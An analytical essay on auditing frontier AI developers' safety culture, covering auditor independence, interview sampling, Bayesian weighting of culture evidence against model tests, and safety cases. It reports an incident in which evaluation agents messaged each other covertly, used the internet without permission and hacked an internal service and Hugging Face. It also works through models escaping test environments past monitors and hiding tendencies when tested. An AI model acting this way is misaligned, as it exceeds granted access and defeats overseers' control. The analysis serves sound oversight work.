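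Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The right to publish without a veto addresses part of his complaint, but not his point about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to supervisors working inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. If METR published something damaging and Anthropic ended the agreement the next day, METR's only remedy would be to tell the public, which might be quite effective while people are paying attention but less so five years from now.

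### Who pays

The Code defines an independent external assessor as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. Anthropic sets similar conditions and adds that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR has also raised commitments of about $71 million, so it could survive losing any one company's goodwill. But it couldn't assess a frontier developer without that developer's permission, which may matter more to it than a fee would.

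Commercial assessors have more to lose. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have turned it down. Mowshowitz sees the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but thinks the company's work for OpenAI is more like a contract than an assessment. Readers could reasonably trust Goodfire's report on what happens inside a model, but they should be more careful when any firm reports that its largest customer has an excellent culture.

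A pollution experiment provides good evidence that who chooses and pays auditors affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a trial there with nearly 500 factories, published in 2013. For some factories, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the trial changed several things at once, the effect of payment alone is unknown.

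If companies kept choosing their own auditors, those auditors could slant a culture audit to please them more easily than the auditors in Gujarat could slant their reports, because nobody can recheck a finding like "staff seem comfortable raising concerns" with a second instrument. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs, and accept standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Paying auditors from a fund financed by all frontier developers, and assigning them by lot, would come closest to what worked in Gujarat.

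### Who chooses the interviewees

Suppose that 100 people at company B work on evaluations, and 20 of them have seen a manager ignore a dangerous result. An auditor interviews 15 of the 100. If she picks them at random, the probability that she misses all 20 witnesses is

$$\frac{\binom{80}{15}}{\binom{100}{15}} \approx 0.026$$

If B picks the 15, the probability can be anything up to 1. Either way, all fifteen might tell her that they have never seen such a thing. If they were a random sample and candid, she could conclude that probably fewer than one in five of the staff had seen it. If B chose them, she would have learned only about those fifteen, and the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 0% to 85%.

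B may have an innocent reason for choosing the interviewees, such as keeping outsiders away from staff who know the details of an unreleased model, or saving busy people's time. The auditor can't see the reason, so she should limit her conclusion in the same way whatever it is. She could also use her right to suggest candidates by submitting 20 names chosen at random and publishing how many B refused. Readers would hardly mind one refusal, but they would learn something about the company from twelve, even without those interviews.

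### What staff risk by talking

A random sample only helps if people answer honestly, and an approved list makes that harder because the company knows who might have talked. If a report quotes an evaluator who felt pressure to soften a result, and only ten evaluators were on the list, her manager can narrow the source to ten people. The auditor can leave out the quotation, but then readers have to trust a general statement about pressure without an example to support it.

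METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Private should mean at least that the company doesn't attend, doesn't learn who accepted the invitation, and can't demand the notes. The auditor would invite many more people than she intended to interview, so that an invitation wouldn't reveal who was interviewed. She would also have to keep the notes secure. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either incident. Notes from fifty confidential interviews at a frontier developer would be a more tempting target than an access key, for journalists and rival companies as well as criminals.

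Privacy also limits what outsiders can check, because a second auditor can't verify an interview if she isn't allowed to know who was interviewed. To get around this, two auditors from different organisations can attend each interview and write up their conclusions separately before comparing them. Auditors can also use interviews mainly to decide which records to check. If three testers at B say that managers ignored a result in March, the auditor can find the result and the launch approval that followed it in the March logs, and publish those without mentioning the interviews.

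## Combining measures of people with tests of models

An auditor may find that managers at company B ignored a doubtful result in March, while B's published test of its model on 520 prompts had a clean result. She can't average the two findings, because one is about people and the other is about a model. But the finding about the managers can affect how much weight she gives the clean result, what she tests next, and whether she expects B to act on bad news.

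An instrument that is good for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

| Purpose | What the assessor asks | Instruments that help | A poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting a test result | If the danger was there, how likely were these testers to find it? | Test logs, search plans, prediction logs, exercises with a practice model | A company-wide climate survey |
| Directing the next test | What do staff suspect that nobody has tested? | Confidential interviews, surveys of single teams, exit surveys | An average score |
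| Judging whether the company will act on bad news | What happened after earlier warnings? | Minutes, release dates, alert records, unannounced drills | A written safety policy |

A climate survey does little to show how much weight B's test result deserves, because even staff who feel free to speak could have chosen the 520 prompts badly. A log of careful tests wouldn't show that B acts on bad news either, because the testers who kept it may have no say over releases. Attitude surveys are mainly useful for deciding what to test, since people who disagree about what a model is are likely to suspect different failures.

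### What diligence is worth

Suppose that 20% of models of a certain kind have a dangerous tendency, such as hiding their mistakes from the people who supervise them. Tests raise a false alarm on 5% of the models that don't have it. A diligent developer's tests catch the tendency 80% of the time, and a careless developer's catch it 30% of the time. All these numbers are invented. If $p$ is the prior probability of the tendency, $s$ the share of cases that the tests catch and $f$ the false alarm rate, then the probability that a model has the tendency despite a clean result is

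$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

The assessor's estimate falls from 20% to 5% after a clean result from a diligent developer, but only to about 16% after one from a careless developer.

She usually won't know which kind of developer she is dealing with. If both kinds are equally likely, the tests catch the tendency 55% of the time on average, and the probability that the model has the tendency despite a clean result is about 11%. If evidence about the company's culture and habits raises the chance that it is diligent to 80%, the average catch rate rises to 70%, and that probability falls to about 7%.

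To get from 50% to 80%, she needs evidence that is four times as likely to turn up at a diligent developer as at a careless one. Test logs might be that strong because they record what the testers did, but a survey probably isn't. If good survey scores identified diligent developers only as well as they identify work crews with few injuries, they would raise the probability of diligence to 62% and lower the probability of the tendency to about 9%.

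In this example, a clean result is slight evidence against diligence, because careless developers miss more problems and so get clean results 90% of the time, compared with 80% for diligent ones. The 11% already accounts for this. A company that cites its clean results as proof of a good culture may therefore be citing evidence that points slightly the other way.

Instead of studying the culture, the assessor could pay outside evaluators to run their own test. If that test also detects 80% of cases and has the same false alarm rate, a clean result lowers the probability from 11% to about 2%.

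### Where the independence assumptions break

The calculation assumes that a developer's diligence is unrelated to whether its model has the tendency. But developers who test carefully may also train carefully. If 10% of diligent developers' models and 30% of careless developers' models had the tendency, the probability that a model had it despite clean test results would be about 2% for a diligent developer and 24% for a careless one. Knowing which kind of developer made the model would then be more useful than in the original calculation. Diligent developers' models could also be more likely to have the tendency, if companies only become careful after their models frighten them.

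The 2% figure also holds only if the outside test misses cases independently of the developer's test. If a model hides the tendency whenever it detects a test, both tests may miss it for the same reason. If the outside test would catch only 30% of the models that the developer's test missed, a clean result would lower the probability from 11% to 8%, a slightly smaller reduction than the culture evidence gave. Outside evaluators who reuse the developer's prompts and software are likely to repeat its mistakes, even if they are financially independent.

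The calculation also assumes that the developer reports every result. Suppose a diligent developer repeats any failed test up to twice and publishes a clean result if one of the three attempts passes. If the attempts are independent, a model with the tendency gets a published clean result 49% of the time instead of 20%, and the probability that a model has the tendency after such a result is 11% instead of 5%. Selective reporting makes this developer's clean result no more informative than one from a developer with a 50% chance of being diligent.

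Evidence about culture has to be independent of the test result. If staff say in a survey that testing was thorough mainly because they have just watched the model pass, an assessor who uses both the survey and the test counts the same result twice.

### The case for buying more tests

For dangers that somebody has already named and knows how to test for, an assessor should spend most of her money on independent tests rather than on measuring culture. On these numbers, even certainty that the developer was diligent would lower the probability only from 11% to 5%, whereas one good outside test lowers it to 2%. Outsiders can also repeat a test and compare the results, which is hard to do with an impression of a company.

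But suppose the model also has a 5% chance of another dangerous tendency that nobody has thought to test for. More tests for the first tendency can push its probability toward zero without changing that 5%. Staff may have suspicions that would help. Suppose an assessor can test only three areas out of ten, and one of the ten contains a serious flaw. If she picks areas at random, a test that catches 80% of flaws will find it 24% of the time. If staff tell her in confidence which three areas worry them most, and those three include the flawed one 60% of the time, the same test will find it 48% of the time. A perfect test of three random areas would find it only 30% of the time. Nobody has measured how often staff would guess right, and the advantage disappears if they do no better than chance.

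Tests also can't show what a developer does when a model fails them. Suppose a developer's test catches the tendency 80% of the time, but managers stop only half of the models that fail. If 20% of the developer's models have the tendency, then 12% of all its models have it and are released anyway. Adding a second, independent test that is just as good lowers this only to about 10%, if managers still stop half of the models that fail at least one test. If managers instead stopped 90% of the models that fail, the figure would drop below 6% with the original test alone. An assessor who can pay for only one improvement therefore needs to know how managers treat models that fail.

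### Organisational claims in a safety case

Developers in several industries combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as a developer's reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. A safety case has to set out its objectives (what "safe enough" means), its arguments, the evidence for them, and the scope within which they hold. Test results alone aren't a safety case, because the developer must also explain why they are sufficient.

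*Safety Cases* (2024), which proposes the method for advanced AI, describes four kinds of argument a developer can make: that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), that it would behave well even if it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe (deference). All four are about AI systems, but an argument from control often depends on people too, since an alert from a monitor achieves little if nobody responds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses combining evidence on models, security and governance in one safety case. A claim about how staff behave could be part of the governance evidence.

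Suppose a developer wants to argue that it can safely run a powerful model inside the company. Whenever the model seriously tries to get out of its test environment, the barriers fail 10% of the time. The monitor notices 80% of attempts, and staff stop the run in time after 70% of alerts. If these are independent, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.8 \times 0.7) = 0.044$$

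If the safety case assumes, without stating it, that staff always respond in time, the estimated chance is 2%, less than half the estimate that accounts for late or missing responses. Even a perfect monitor would leave a 3% chance, because staff would still let 30% of the runs continue.

The developer should write the assumption as a claim, for example that staff stop the run within 30 minutes of a serious alert, and test it with unannounced drills. If staff stopped 14 of 20 staged runs in time, the true rate would probably be between 46% and 88%, and the chance of a successful attempt between about 3% and 6%. A high culture score would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because people can sincerely value safety and still miss an alert.

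OpenAI says that its new outside assessments complement its safety cases. As Mowshowitz quotes the claims OpenAI has set for Apollo Research, Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests elicit subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The list could also include an organisational claim, currently missing, that somebody would act on what was detected. Apollo will receive records of flagged behaviour and of interventions during training, which could help to test that claim.

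People's habits also affect how well others can criticise a safety case. Reviewers from outside Google DeepMind examined its argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developer). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends naming the company as the safety case's author, because the company takes responsibility for the release and people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism. It also recommends that a safety case list which changes to the model or its deployment would invalidate it. The claim about 30 minutes could likewise become invalid, for instance if a manager overruled an alert.

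Critics say that safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write or review. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that adoption is limited and inconsistent. It cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. An organisational claim would be especially easy to leave unchecked, and the companies with the worst cultures would themselves write the claims that their cultures are good.

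### Warnings and decisions before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 contains an unusually detailed account of how a frontier developer handled warnings. The dates below come from that report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed or decided |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages in an unintended way and using the internet without permission |
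| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 5–6 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service, took it offline and made fixes |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 17 July | A day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
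| 19–21 July | A further alert led OpenAI to its own agents; it told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

OpenAI says that in early July the importance of the communication between agents wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. A team at the company had seen some of this communication nearly six weeks earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the company's monitoring didn't warn the researchers running the evaluation either. OpenAI concedes that in hindsight "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

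The evaluation was meant to show how capable the models were at finding and exploiting security flaws, and OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI didn't create a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task until after the incident. In preliminary experiments, that tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's products. Testing only the product version would therefore have given reassuring results, even though the danger was in the research version. What the internal team noticed in May concerned behaviour that the existing tests weren't designed to measure, which was a good reason to build the missing test.

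OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but the company made it after learning exactly what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had stopped the evaluation, and on 27 June staff had an alert but let the evaluation run. OpenAI now expects teams to pause an activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also working on software to end evaluations when nobody answers an alert, and on clearer rules about who may decide to pause. An assessor could use the alert records to check whether teams follow the 30-minute rule.

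None of this settles whether OpenAI's culture was to blame. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a scheme from aviation that classifies the causes of an accident at four levels, including organisational influences and unsafe supervision. The advice of 27 June belongs under supervision in that scheme, and the failure to connect what different teams knew belongs under organisational influences. But the on-call staff may have thought they were dealing with an ordinary security problem, may not have heard what the other team saw in May, or may have been reluctant to delay a test. Only the last would be clear evidence that safety had low priority. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a press report of pressure to hurry, but that isn't a finding of either published review.

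The outside review can't decide the matter because it was about the agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training were out of scope. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and weren't asked to confirm it. They also disclose that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

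The public therefore knows about OpenAI's decisions mostly from OpenAI itself. Its admissions are fairly credible because they make the company look bad, but outsiders can't tell what it left out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes in which outsiders can interview staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing before release. Without equally detailed accounts of the warnings at those companies, it is hard to say whether OpenAI handled its warnings unusually badly.

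### Four combinations

An assessor with both kinds of evidence can be in one of four positions. The probabilities below come from the invented example, where "good culture" means the diligent developer and "poor culture" means the careless one.

| Culture | Test | Probability of the tendency | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Clean | 5% | Accept the result for the version tested, and ask staff what nobody has tested |
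| Poor | Clean | 16% | Treat the result as unconfirmed, and require an outside test before release |
| Good | Failed | 80% | Hold the release, let the company diagnose the problem, and have outsiders test the fix |
| Poor | Failed | 60% | Hold the release, have outsiders diagnose the problem, and inform the board or a regulator |

Among models whose developer has a good culture and whose test came back clean, one in twenty still has the tendency. If the harm could be severe, the assessor should want an outside test here too. A clean result would lower the probability to about 1%.

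When a company like B passes its own test, outside evaluators should test the model again with their own prompts, and the assessor should search the logs for runs that B didn't report. If the model passes the outside test too, the probability falls to about 4%. That may be low enough for a limited release, but the assessor would still have no reason to expect B to respond well if users later reported a problem.

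When a model fails a test at a company with a good safety culture, the staff who found the problem are probably the best people to diagnose it. They might still fix only the examples they found, so outsiders should test the new version with prompts the company hasn't seen. At a company with a poor safety culture, staff might simply rerun the test until the model passes, so the assessor should report the failure directly to someone who can block the release.

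Real companies won't always fit the table. If a company has scrupulous testers but managers who ignore them, the assessor can trust a clean result but not the company's response to a failed one, so she should judge the two separately before deciding which row applies. If she knows nothing about a company's culture, she should use the coin-toss figure of 11% after a clean test. She shouldn't use the 5% figure for diligent developers if the company refuses to let anyone examine its culture.

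### Why a good culture score should never offset a failed test

Suppose a regulator gives each company a mark out of 100 for its tests and another for its culture, averages them and sets the pass mark at 60. A company with 30 for tests and 90 for culture would pass, which would be a mistake even if both marks were accurate.

An assessor should worry more about a failed test when the testers are better. In the example, a model that fails has an 80% chance of having the tendency if its developer is diligent and a 60% chance if its developer is careless. The false alarm rate is the same at both developers, but the diligent developer's tests catch more real cases, so a larger share of the models that fail them have the tendency.

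This depends on the assumptions. If diligent developers' models were less likely to have the tendency in the first place (10% against 30%, as before), a failed test would mean a 64% chance of the tendency at a diligent developer and 72% at a careless one. A good culture would then be mildly reassuring, but nobody should release a model with a 64% chance of a dangerous tendency. Diligent developers might also use harsher tests that raise more false alarms. If their tests flagged 20% of harmless models, a failure would mean only a 50% chance of the tendency. A culture score can't show whether this particular alarm was false, so somebody would have to find out by reading the transcripts and repeating the test under rules written down beforehand.

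Even under an absolute rule, careful people needn't obey a test if they can show that it is broken, for example because the scoring software counted refusals as harmful answers. An outsider can check that, and the same evidence would excuse B just as well as A. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit without gaining undue influence over its conclusions. But A shouldn't be able to argue that the failure matters less because its staff are conscientious.

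The rule that a high culture score cannot cancel a failed test also protects the culture measure. Without it, a company with a bad result a week before launch would find it cheaper to coach its staff for the next survey than to retrain its model. A good safety culture also involves acting on unwelcome results, so a company that used its score to release a model that had failed would give the assessor a reason to lower the score. Low scores need no such rule, and an assessor can reasonably respond to one by demanding more tests.
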